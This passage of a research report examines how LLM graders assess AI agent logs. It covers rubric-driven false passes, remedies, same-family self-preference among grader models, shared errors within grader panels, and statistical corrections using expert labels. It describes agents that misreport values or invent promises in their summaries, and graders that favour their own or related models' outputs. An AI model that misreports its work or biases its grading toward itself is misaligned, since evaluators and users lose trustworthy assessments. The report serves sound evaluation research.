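When a grader passes the run on the vague criterion, the false pass comes from the rubric, not from a misreading by the grader. The criterion doesn't specify which checks the agent must make, and removing damaged cells is a check of the data.

Without the words "by any valid method", the grader might fail an agent that discovered the swap by comparing genetic variants instead of checking XIST and RPS4Y1. But experts can write such a precise criterion only if they know about the swap, as LatchBio did because it deliberately swapped labels in its mouse tasks. For problems they don't know about, they can only ask whether the agent made the usual checks.

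### Evidence for the remedies

A precise criterion tells the grader which step to look for, so it can notice when that step is missing. Fox and colleagues found that this works at least partly for clinical notes. Their best prompt tells the grader to list the facts in the consultation and then check whether each one appears in the note. It caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and flagged 6.2% of the correct ones. The best of their eight original scoring methods caught 8.3% at a similar false-alarm rate. The new prompt also let the model reason before answering, which may explain some of the gain.

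Grading smaller units of work also helps. In *Time to REFLECT*, GPT-5.4 detected 37.1% of the planted reasoning errors when it graded whole logs with a rubric, and 55.7% when it graded them step by step. Rubrics had less consistent effects. A rubric raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection of errors in report sections from 23.2% to 56.9%, but didn't improve its step-by-step grading of logs. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, did worse on log steps with the rubric.

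**Reference answers.** A reference helps most when the grader can compare it directly with what the agent reported. Ghafouri's graders became much better at catching misreported values when given the patient record's actual responses, with paired discrimination rising by 0.64. Advani gave three graders the correct specification of each customer-service task, which is harder to compare directly with an agent's claims. One grader's AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.63, another's rose from 0.49 to 0.53, and the third's didn't improve.

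The reference that a grader compares work against also has to be correct. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public data sets against the original conversations, and every note had at least one important discrepancy. A grader that treats such a note as correct will fail some correct work and pass some work that repeats the note's mistakes.

*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, requires the grader to return the part of the log responsible for each violation it reports. This makes failures easier to check, but the grader can still pass a log without citing any evidence. To reduce false passes, a biology rubric should require the grader to quote a line of code or output before giving credit.

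Even a grader that cites evidence can be wrong. The one in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* made 19 false positives. Of its 18 positive verdicts that rested only on symptoms, 15 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 33. Evaluators could similarly use a grader's citations to choose biology logs for expert review, starting with criteria that the grader passed based only on the agent's prose.

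**An "unknown" option.** That grader could also answer "ambiguous", so a grader that has the option won't necessarily use it when it should. Leaving unknown items out of the score can also hide failures, as it did on the microscopy runs. Evaluators should report the number of unknowns and have an expert review a sample.

**Penalties for critical errors.** An ordinary total can give a high score to an analysis with one fatal mistake. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for harmful or incorrect statements. It divides the sum by the maximum positive points and sets negative results to zero. With five biology criteria worth 10 points each, an agent that missed only the sample swap would score 80% without penalties. A 10-point penalty for relying on swapped labels would lower this to 60%, and a 40-point penalty would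 lower it to zero.

On 50 medical cases, this method's scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a grader that gave one overall score. Yan and colleagues also wrote separate criteria for each case based on physicians' answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the penalties contributed. With large penalties, a single false alarm can also wipe out a good run's score.

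**Hiding the agent's summary.** Advani removed the closing message from the customer-service logs. The AUC rose for four of five graders, but the average gain was only about 0.03, and the highest AUC was 0.64. With roughly 200 logs, a difference this small could be chance. The rest of the conversation may also contain confident claims, so removing only the last message may not be enough.

The agent's summary also needs grading, because a biologist would read it and act on it. The step-checking grader in *trajectory-judge* rarely compared the agent's reply with the evidence. It caught all eight replies with an invented promise of a voucher, but only 1 of 42 with other invented promises. For biology logs, evaluators could have a model grade the work without the summary, then use a separate call to check each claim in the summary against the code and output.

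A conventional program could do some of this checking. Ghafouri wrote one that applies fixed rules to each log, such as comparing reported values with those in the patient record. It caught 70% of the misreported values, compared with an average of 49% for the model graders, but missed every wrong code. The program and graders together caught 97% of all planted errors when a log was flagged if either the program or a majority of the six graders flagged it. In biology, a similar program could check whether the number of significant genes in the summary matches the output table, while the model grader assesses the choice of statistical test.

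## Comparisons between grader models and same-family preference

The errors in the previous section can mislead a grader no matter which model produced the log. Other errors help some source models more than others, and these matter most when a developer grades its own model. A developer may prefer its own grader because it is cheap to run and keeps the logs of an unreleased agent inside the company. But if the grader gives related models a few extra points, the developer's model will look better than it is compared with competitors. Grading more logs won't correct this, because each of the model's logs gets the same bonus. In a test of hazardous biology skills, the bonus would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

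### Four explanations for a high score

A Claude grader may give a Claude agent's log a high score for several reasons. The log may be better than the others, in which case the score is correct. If the grader and the agent are the same model, the grader may favour its own output. The grader may also favour Anthropic's models in general, which is same-family preference. Or it may favour a familiar style, such as a certain way of commenting code, in which case it would also favour a competitor's model that writes the same way.

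The right response depends on why the grader scored a log higher. Switching to another model from the same developer only stops the grader from scoring its own output. A grader from a different developer also avoids same-family preference, but it may still prefer certain styles. If the log really is better, any correction makes the score less accurate.

### A test for same-family preference

A simple model treats each score as a sum:

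score = task + source model + grader + same-family term

The task term reflects how easy the task is, the source-model term reflects how good that model's work is on average, and the grader term reflects how lenient the grader is. The same-family term applies only when the grader and the source model come from the same developer. Estimating this term requires holding correctness fixed, and the simplest way to do that is to have every grader score the same logs.

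In this invented example, developers A and B each have a source model and a grader:

| | Model A's logs | Model B's logs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Grader B | 60 | 45 | 15 |

Grader A shows no preference for its own developer's model, Model A, so the same-family term is zero. Both graders score Model A 15 points above the other model, and Grader A scores both models 10 points higher than Grader B does. Model A is therefore better, and Grader A is more lenient.

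The result changes if each grader adds 4 points for its own family:

| | Model A's logs | Model B's logs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 74 | 55 | 19 |
| Grader B | 60 | 49 | 11 |

One grader puts Model A 19 points ahead and the other puts it 11 points ahead. The 8-point difference is the interaction, and it equals the sum of the two graders' same-family preferences. We can't tell from the four averages alone whether the 8 points come equally from both graders or entirely from one. Grader B looks fair in the raw scores because Model B's weaker work hides the bonus Grader B gives it.

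Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found the same illusion in real data. They had graders from four families of open-weight models choose between pairs of answers to general questions 9,312 times. The Qwen grader supported its own family's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, while the Yi grader supported its own no more than the others. But these differences partly reflected quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When they compared how different graders treated the same family's answers, both graders favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

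An interaction can also appear without favouritism if one grader uses more of the scale. Suppose Grader A gives scores of 80 and 50, and Grader B gives the same two logs 65 and 55. The interaction is 20 points, but Grader A may just exaggerate a real difference. Comparing ranks instead of scores reduces this problem.

### Source models in the biology logs

LatchBio's spatial benchmark has the right kind of data for this test, because four graders scored the same 792 logs. Diks and colleagues adjusted the process scores for the task and the endpoint result, including partial credit. After this adjustment, scores still differed by source model, from 26.8 points below what the model predicted to 11.6 points above. The unadjusted figures show the pattern too:

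| Source model | Runs passed (of 72) | Average turns | Average process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 28 | about 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 61 | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 43 | about 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 23 | about 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 24 | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 37 | about 56% |

All four graders came from Anthropic or OpenAI, as did the source models with the highest process scores. Kimi, two Grok models and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 23% and 38%.

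Simple same-family preference can explain only a small part of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the two GPT graders favoured GPT logs and the two Claude graders didn't, averaging the four scores would halve the bonus. The GPT graders would therefore have to add about 33 points to account for the whole gap, which would put them in sharp disagreement with the Claude graders about GPT logs. But two graders' scores for the same log differed by only 6.2 points on average, and all four graders ranked the source models in broadly the same order.

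The graders could still favour both families, perhaps because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models work similarly. They could also both reward something unrelated to family, such as explaining each step. Or the agents' work may really have differed. When LatchBio's reviewers read 75 of the logs, they found that OpenAI and Anthropic agents most often failed at the final decision, after a substantial analysis. Gemini agents often compared the wrong groups or mishandled data, and Grok and Kimi agents tended to do shallower analyses. Such differences would justify different process scores, and adjusting for the endpoint result can't remove them when almost every run fails. However, the reviewers chose some of these logs because of their process scores, so their findings aren't fully independent of the graders.

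Graders from other families would help narrow this down. If a Gemini grader also scored Gemini 3.5 Flash far below GPT-5.5, a bias towards OpenAI and Anthropic models would be less likely. If the gap disappeared, the Gemini grader might be favouring its own family, and a grader from yet another developer could help check this. But even a large panel of graders couldn't distinguish a shared bias from a real difference in quality, so biologists would have to score the same logs.

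Comparing the gap between Claude and GPT graders' scores on Claude logs with the same gap on GPT logs would show whether there is a smaller same-family preference in the existing data. Diks and colleagues chart each grader's scores by source model but don't report this comparison.

The single-cell benchmark has a similar pattern. Logs from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 received high process scores, GLM's were in the middle and Grok's were lower. Diks and colleagues don't name the four graders, so readers can't tell which source models shared a developer with a grader. But one comparison doesn't depend on family, because it is between runs of the same model, Opus 4.8, in two agent programs, Claude Code and Pi. Opus passed 16 of 63 runs in Claude Code and 13 in Pi, yet its process scores were slightly higher in Pi. The difference of three passes could easily be chance. If the reversal is real,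 it must come from how the two programs shape the agent's work or its log.

### A second grader for laboratory protocols

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains enough data to calculate the interaction for biology answers rather than logs. Nine models had to adapt published laboratory protocols to new experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine, graded all the answers, including its own. As a check, Claude Opus 5, also one of the nine, graded the answers to 20 of the 149 tasks.

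| Source model | Score from Terra | Score from Opus 5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.0 | 65.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.6 | 54.9 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.5 | 51.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5 | 47.9 | 5.4 |
| Average of the five other models | 36.1 | 40.8 | 4.7 |

The two graders gave the same mark (0, 1 or 2) in 81.2% of cases. Opus 5 gave all nine models higher scores than Terra did, and none of the nine 95% intervals for the difference includes zero. The difference was largest for Opus 5's own answers. But Sivakumar and colleagues write in their main text that the graders showed no significant scoring differences.

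For the two graders' own answers, the interaction is 10.6 − 4.8 = 5.8 points. Terra doesn't seem to be the cause, because OpenAI's models gained about a point more than the five models from other developers when Opus 5 replaced Terra as grader. If Terra favoured OpenAI's models, they should have gained less.

Some of the extra credit from Opus 5 may reflect a difference in grading scale, because better answers tended to gain more and its own answers were the best. A straight line fitted to the other eight models predicts a gain of about 7.7 points for answers of that quality, which leaves about 3 points as possible self-preference. That figure is very uncertain because there were only 20 tasks. There are also no expert labels, so Opus 5 may have been right to give the extra credit.

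Opus 5 ranked first with both graders, so its win doesn't depend on grading itself. But its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was larger when it graded itself (10.7 points) than when Terra was the grader (7.4 points).

### Evidence from other fields

An early paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), found that models could recognise their own text in tasks such as summarising news, and favoured it. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a grader scores its own text higher than other models' text, its own text may actually be better.

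Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for quality by having three people rate each of 5,364 answers and summaries from nine models. They estimated how strongly each grader's scores rise with the human ratings, which also accounts for graders using more or less of the scale. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, and GPT and Claude graders favoured related models. Llama and Mistral graders showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own text too low. The self-preference was about 0.02 on a scale where most averages were between 0.90 and 1, which is small but similar to the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three raters agreed in 81% of cases, but their agreement beyond chance was low, so their ratings may have missed some differences in quality.

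Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided human ratings by using requirements that a program can check. They divided each grader's false-pass rate on its own work by its false-pass rate on work from other families. On programming problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for Gemma 3 27B. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would raise its ratio. When Pombal and colleagues compared code that was similarly hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15. GPT-5's ratios are probably based on few mistakes, because it graded 97% of the items correctly.

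On medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers no more leniently than those of unrelated models. The reference was a majority vote of five models, so it may share some of their biases.

More recent models also show the effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a model put its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smaller of two Qwen models. The study has no doctors' ratings yet, so it can't rule out that a model was sometimes right to rank its own answer higher.

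The choice of measure can reverse whether a model appears to favor its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other models did on a scale of 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This is possible if Terra grades all answers strictly, but its own less strictly than the rest.

Ansari and colleagues also found that models ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than models from other families did. They note that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it can't isolate same-family preference. But if the two averages give every model equal weight, combining them implies a preference of about 1.4 places for a model's own answer and 1.2 for the other answer from its family, both measured against graders from other families. A developer that replaces its grader with another model from the same family would therefore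 avoid little of the bias.

Studies disagree about whether familiar style causes same-family preference. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each grader. Text from the grader's own family was about twice as predictable per token, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Pombal and colleagues found that a model's preference for its own output persisted on programming problems even when they compared only highly predictable text.

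These figures probably overstate the risk for biology logs, which graders usually score one at a time against a rubric. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when graders compared two answers directly. Ansari and colleagues used simulated consultations, which are closer to agent logs than single answers are, and found an average preference of only about 0.6 places. The preference didn't clearly change between two and eight turns, but biology logs are far longer.

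### Outside graders, mixed panels and hidden names

An outside grader, meaning one from a developer with no model in the comparison, can't show same-family preference, though it may still favour a style. Claude Sonnet 5, the single fixed grader for the microscopy benchmark, is an outside grader in comparisons among GPT agents, but not in comparisons that include Claude agents.

When every major developer has a model in the comparison, an evaluator could leave out each grader's scores for its own family, but would first have to adjust for any differences in the graders' leniency. Without that adjustment, Model A in the first invented example would keep only its 60 from Grader B, and Model B only its 55 from Grader A. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 5, although neither grader had a same-family preference.

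If a panel has one grader from each of four families, and each adds 4 points for its own family, the average score rises by 1 point for every family on the panel and stays the same for the others. This doesn't affect comparisons between families on the panel as long as the graders' preferences are equally strong, but they may not be. Awuni and colleagues' estimates range from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

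Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five graders from different families. On programming problems, the vote lowered the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2, so the panel was still much more likely to accept faulty code from GPT-5 than from other models. On simple writing instructions, the vote made no statistically significant difference.

Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, used a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro to grade financial reports by ten AI products. Removing one grader at a time barely changed the products' rankings. Google's product stayed third without the Gemini grader, and ChatGPT lost one place without the GPT grader, but only because it had been almost tied with Qwen.

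This is reassuring about the ranking, but it's a weak test for same-family preference. Luan and colleagues had already discarded about three quarters of the criteria because the three graders disagreed on them for at least one of the ten reports. Favouritism by one grader would have shown up as this kind of disagreement. Their published results also include no Anthropic products, so removing the Claude grader reveals little about whether it favours Claude.

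Hiding which model wrote an answer seems to do little to reduce same-family preference. Ansari and colleagues hid the names in their main experiment and still found a clear preference. When they showed the names on 200 questions, the preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Graders must therefore be responding mainly to the text itself. In a biology log, that text includes code, comments and reasoning, which would stay the same if the model's name were removed.

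### Errors that a panel shares

A panel of graders reduces errors that its members make independently. Suppose each of five graders wrongly accepts 20% of flawed analyses. A majority vote will accept about 6% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if all five accept the same flawed analyses.

The same applies to average scores. If each grader's error has a part that all graders share and a part of its own, then for n graders:

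variance of the panel's error = variance of the shared part + variance of the individual part / n

Adding graders reduces only the last term. That term includes same-family preference if every model family has its own grader, but a preference common to all language models is in the shared part.

Pombal and colleagues measured shared errors on requirements that every source model had failed. The correct verdict was always "fail", so graders that made independent mistakes would agree no more often than chance. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement among five graders from different families was 0.31 for writing instructions (based on only 60 items) and 0.15 for code. By the standard formula for correlated errors, averaging these five graders would reduce error only as much as averaging about two independent graders on the instructions, or three on the code.

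A panel can also be unanimous where experts disagree with one another. Luan and colleagues compared their panel with three financial analysts on 4,052 judgements. The panel was unanimous on 3,436. Of those 3,436, the analysts unanimously gave the opposite verdict on only 38, but they were split on another 569.

Luan and colleagues' panel did well on finance reports, but biology logs may contain more mistakes that all graders miss. In the psoriasis run, graders from five developers could all accept the wrong label "natural killer cells", and a sixth with similar training would probably accept it too. An evaluator would need evidence from outside the panel to find the mistake, such as a biologist's reading of the marker table.

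## How expert labels correct a grader's scores

An evaluator can use expert labels to correct a grader's average score, as well as to find mistakes that a whole panel of graders shares. The evaluator compares the labels with the grader's scores on the same logs, estimates how far off the grader is, and uses that estimate to correct the grader's average for the logs that no expert read.

### How errors distort a success rate

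Two numbers describe a grader that gives pass-or-fail verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of correct work that it accepts, or 100% minus the false-fail rate. Specificity is the share of wrong work that it rejects, or 100% minus the false-pass rate. Together with the true success rate, they determine the rate that the grader reports:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

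The first term is the correct work that the grader accepts, and the second is the wrong work that it lets through. Suppose the true rate is 5.9%, the share of runs that passed the endpoint check on LatchBio's spatial benchmark, and the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%:

0.059 × 0.95 + 0.941 × 0.10 = 0.056 + 0.094 = 0.150

The grader's reported rate is 15%, about two and a half times the true rate of 5.9%, and 63% of the logs it accepts are wrong. It also understates the differences between agents. If a better agent doubled the true rate to 11.8%, the reported rate would rise only to 20%.

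*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same grader overstates low success rates and understates high ones. False passes and false fails cancel out when the true success rate equals the false-pass rate divided by the sum of both error rates. In this example, that true success rate is 67%.

A poor grader can therefore look accurate by luck. On the microscopy runs, among the criteria that both the biologist and the model grader decided, the biologist passed 73% and the model passed 75%, even though the model passed 27% of the criteria that the biologist failed. The model's errors nearly cancelled out because 73% is close to its crossover point of 79%. With the same error rates, an agent that met only 30% of the criteria would score 47%.

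A sensitivity of 95% may also be optimistic for agent logs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested general-purpose models on 292 web-agent logs, 32% of which experts had labeled as successes. When these models accepted a log, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they accepted only 35% to 65% of the successes. A grader in the middle of both ranges would report a success rate of about 19% instead of 32%.

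### Undoing the distortion

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. It only takes some rearranging. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

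In the example, this is (0.150 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.050 / 0.85 = 0.059, the rate we started with.

Evaluators have to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from expert labels. When success is rare, a small error in the specificity estimate changes the corrected success rate a lot. If the grader passes 15% of logs and its sensitivity is 95%, the corrected rate is 5.9% for a specificity of 90%, but 11.1% for a specificity of 95% and zero for 85%. Experts would have to read about 140 logs of failed runs to estimate the specificity to within 5 percentage points.

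The correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the result by 1.2 points when the denominator is 0.85 and by 5 points when it is 0.2. When the denominator is zero, the grader is no better than guessing and the formula is undefined.

The corrected rate can be negative if the grader passes a smaller share of items than its estimated false-pass rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether recommended products and films exist in a catalogue. For films, specificity was estimated from 3 labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared reviews of scientific papers, set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%, the false-pass rate implied by a specificity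 of 91 out of 94.

This kind of correction cannot recover defects that the grader never flags. In one batch of conversations with transaction agents in *Catching One in Five* (2026), human reviewers confirmed 23 defects but the grader flagged none, so the corrected count was also zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that doesn't require the grader's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the grader has scored all 792 spatial logs and accepted 15%.

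1. Experts label 100 logs chosen at random, without seeing the grader's verdicts.
2. The evaluator compares the two sets of verdicts on these 100 logs. If the grader accepted 15 and the experts 6, the average expert-minus-grader difference is −9 points.
3. The evaluator adds this difference to the grader's average on all the logs: 15% − 9 = 6%.

The method works for scores as well as verdicts. If a grader's process scores average 58 across all the logs, and the experts' scores average 8 points lower than the grader's on the sample, the corrected average is 50.

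The basic version trusts the grader fully and then subtracts its average error. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the grader a weight that depends on how well it predicts the experts' labels:

estimate = expert average on the sample + weight × (grader average on the other logs − grader average on the sample)

With a weight of zero, this is the experts' average. The table shows how precise each method would be with 100 random expert labels and the grader from the example. The margins are approximate because a random sample would contain only about six successes.

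| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 15.0% | ±2.5 points |
| Expert labels alone | 5.9% | ±4.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.9% | ±7.5 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 5.9% | ±6.4 points |
| PPI++ | 5.9% | ±3.9 points |

Using the grader alone gives the smallest margin of error, but the estimate is wrong. Two of the three corrections are less precise than averaging the 100 expert labels alone. The grader is wrong on 9.7% of the logs, while only 5.9% are successes, so estimating its errors is harder than estimating the success rate directly. PPI++ is more precise because it gives the grader a weight of only about a third.

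Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of expert labels that a corrected estimate is worth:

effective labels = expert labels / (1 − r² × (1 − share of logs labelled))

Here r is the correlation between the grader's and the experts' scores. In the example, r² is 0.31, so 100 expert labels combined with the grader's scores are as useful as 138 expert labels alone. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use.

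By this standard, the biology graders don't save much expert time. Process scores on the spatial benchmark had a correlation of 0.24 with the endpoint check. If experts agreed with that check, 100 of their labels would be worth only 105 labels used without the grader. On the microscopy runs, the grader's and the biologist's process scores had a higher correlation of 0.54, but even with an unlimited number of runs, each label would be worth only 1.4 labels used without the grader. That correlation comes from 20 runs, so the true value could be quite different.

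### Intervals in published studies

Most published tests of these corrections use votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, rather than agent logs. Lee and colleagues estimated how often people preferred each of six models, using GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and human votes on 10% of the answer pairs. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the true rate at least 95% of the time.

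Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, used more recent data from the same site and also labelled 10%. Their 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with basic prediction-powered inference, and 27 to 30 with PPI++. Their graders were poor, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to only 1.14 to 1.46, and the labelled 10% contained only 41 to 49 human votes.

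PPI++ is clearly the best of the three, but an evaluator with a limited budget needs to know how it compares with human votes alone. A standard calculation for 41 to 49 votes alone gives a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than with PPI++, so these graders seem to have added no precision. Lee and colleagues compared human votes alone with a Rogan–Gladen estimate for seven graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the votes alone would have been more precise in every case. On AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot answers, however, GPT-4.1 mini was already accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone.

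The only published test on biology is about short answers, and it went badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
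|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse, and its interval would have wrongly convinced a reader that Qwen was better. The grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for Gemma, which means it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The sum was 1.38 for Qwen, so no single pair of error rates fitted both models. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated the lead so much that its interval missed the true value. On the maths questions, where the grader was better and the two models were almost tied, the PPI++ intervals contained the true difference.

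Even a grader that agrees closely with experts needs correction. In Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail scores, a grader with a kappa of 0.81 could produce a statistically significant difference between two equally good systems 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. If a grader has a slight bias toward one system and little random error, the bias appears so consistently in its scores that it looks like a real difference in a statistical test.

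### The LongDS-Bench audit

All these methods depend on how the evaluator chose the labelled sample. Readers can easily misinterpret an audit such as the one in *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 68 data-analysis tasks on subjects such as business and geoscience. Each task is a series of about 33 questions, many of which depend on earlier answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers by comparing them with stored ones, and didn't see the agents' logs.

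Three people then regraded 450 of the answers, 150 each, without seeing the grader's verdicts. Xu and colleagues balanced the sample, taking 225 answers the grader had accepted and 225 it had rejected. (Their table of results adds up to 229 and 221, but the difference hardly affects the calculations here.) The human checkers found 22 false passes and 9 false fails, so they agreed with the grader on 93% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.86.

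The checkers considered 212 answers correct, and the grader had accepted 203 of them, or 96%. This figure overstates the grader's sensitivity on a hard test, because the checked sample included equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers. If the grader accepts only 10% of answers on a hard test, rejected answers are nine times as common as accepted ones, so false fails make up a much larger share of the correct answers.

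Weighting the audited answers adjusts for this. If the grader accepts 100 of the test's 1,000 answers and rejects 900, each accepted answer in the audit represents 0.44 answers in the test, and each rejected answer represents 4.

| | Audit sample | Test with 10% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | 203 | 90 |
| Accepted but wrong | 22 | 10 |
| Rejected but correct | 9 | 36 |
| Rejected and wrong | 216 | 864 |
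| Sensitivity | 203 / 212 = 96% | 90 / 126 = 71% |
| Specificity | 216 / 238 = 91% | 864 / 874 = 99% |

The grader understates the true success rate in this test, which is 12.6%. An evaluator who put the unadjusted 96% and 91% into the Rogan–Gladen formula would get 0.9% instead.

The adjusted sensitivity is also quite uncertain because it depends heavily on the nine false fails. The 95% interval for their share of the rejected answers is about 2% to 7%, which gives a sensitivity between 57% and 83%.

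Another assumption behind the table is that an accepted answer is as likely to be correct in the new test as in the audit. This is reasonable if the evaluator is only reweighting a balanced sample to match the test it came from. For a harder test, it may be more plausible to assume, as Lee and colleagues do, that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The LongDS-Bench grader accepted about 41% of answers on average, and weighting the audit to that rate gives a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 93%. If these stayed the same on a test where the grader accepted 10% of answers, the true success rate would be about 4%, a third of the 12.6% in the table. The audit can't show which assumption is right, so experts would have to label some answers from the new test.

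### How many checks are enough

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The guide recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It leaves tests of agents to other guides but notes that many of its practices apply to them too.

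A spot check of 20 logs without a single mistake may sound reassuring. But if a grader is wrong on a share e of logs, the chance of seeing no mistake in n independent checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is therefore:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 14% for 20 checks and 5% for 60. An evaluator would need about 300 clean checks to get it below 1%.

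These limits apply separately to false passes and false fails. Twenty random logs from a benchmark with a 5.9% success rate contain about one success, so they provide almost no information about how often the grader rejects correct work. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), the grader agreed with people on 48 of 50 web-agent answers, but it accepted only seven answers, and one of those was wrong. The 95% interval for the share of accepted answers that are wrong runs from less than 1% to 58%.

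Even if experts check 60 of the logs a grader rejected and find no mistakes, 60 can be too few. If the grader rejected 85% of all logs, up to 4% of all logs could still be successes that it missed. On the spatial benchmark, that would be most of the successes.

### Choosing logs for a spot check

The grader's verdicts can make the expert sample more efficient. In the example with 792 logs, experts could read 50 random accepted logs and 50 random rejected ones. The evaluator then weights the two results by how common each verdict is:

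true rate = 0.15 × share correct among accepted logs + 0.85 × share correct among rejected logs

This method has a margin of about ±2.4 points, compared with ±4.6 for 100 logs chosen at random and ±3.9 for PPI++. It is more precise because most successes are among the few accepted logs, and a random sample would include only about 15 accepted logs. The ±2.4 margin is somewhat too small, because experts will probably find no successes among the 50 rejected logs, and even then up to 5% of all logs could be missed successes. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample grouped by the grader's scores, and adding a more complex correction only if it improves the result enough to justify the extra effort.

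Experts should also read some logs that look suspicious, such as those where the graders disagree or where a pass is based only on the agent's own summary. These targeted checks help discover new kinds of mistakes, but including them in the average as if the logs were chosen at random would make the grader look worse than it is. An evaluator can report them separately or weight each log based on its known chance of selection. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that it is efficient to collect more human ratings for the types of work where the grader predicts them poorly.

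Experts have to label the logs without knowing the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on its labelling form, and acknowledges that this draws labels towards the verdict. Evaluators also shouldn't use the same logs to improve the grader's instructions and to measure its errors. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments, such as rewording the prompt after looking at disagreements, to cheating, because the grader will then look more accurate on those logs than on others.

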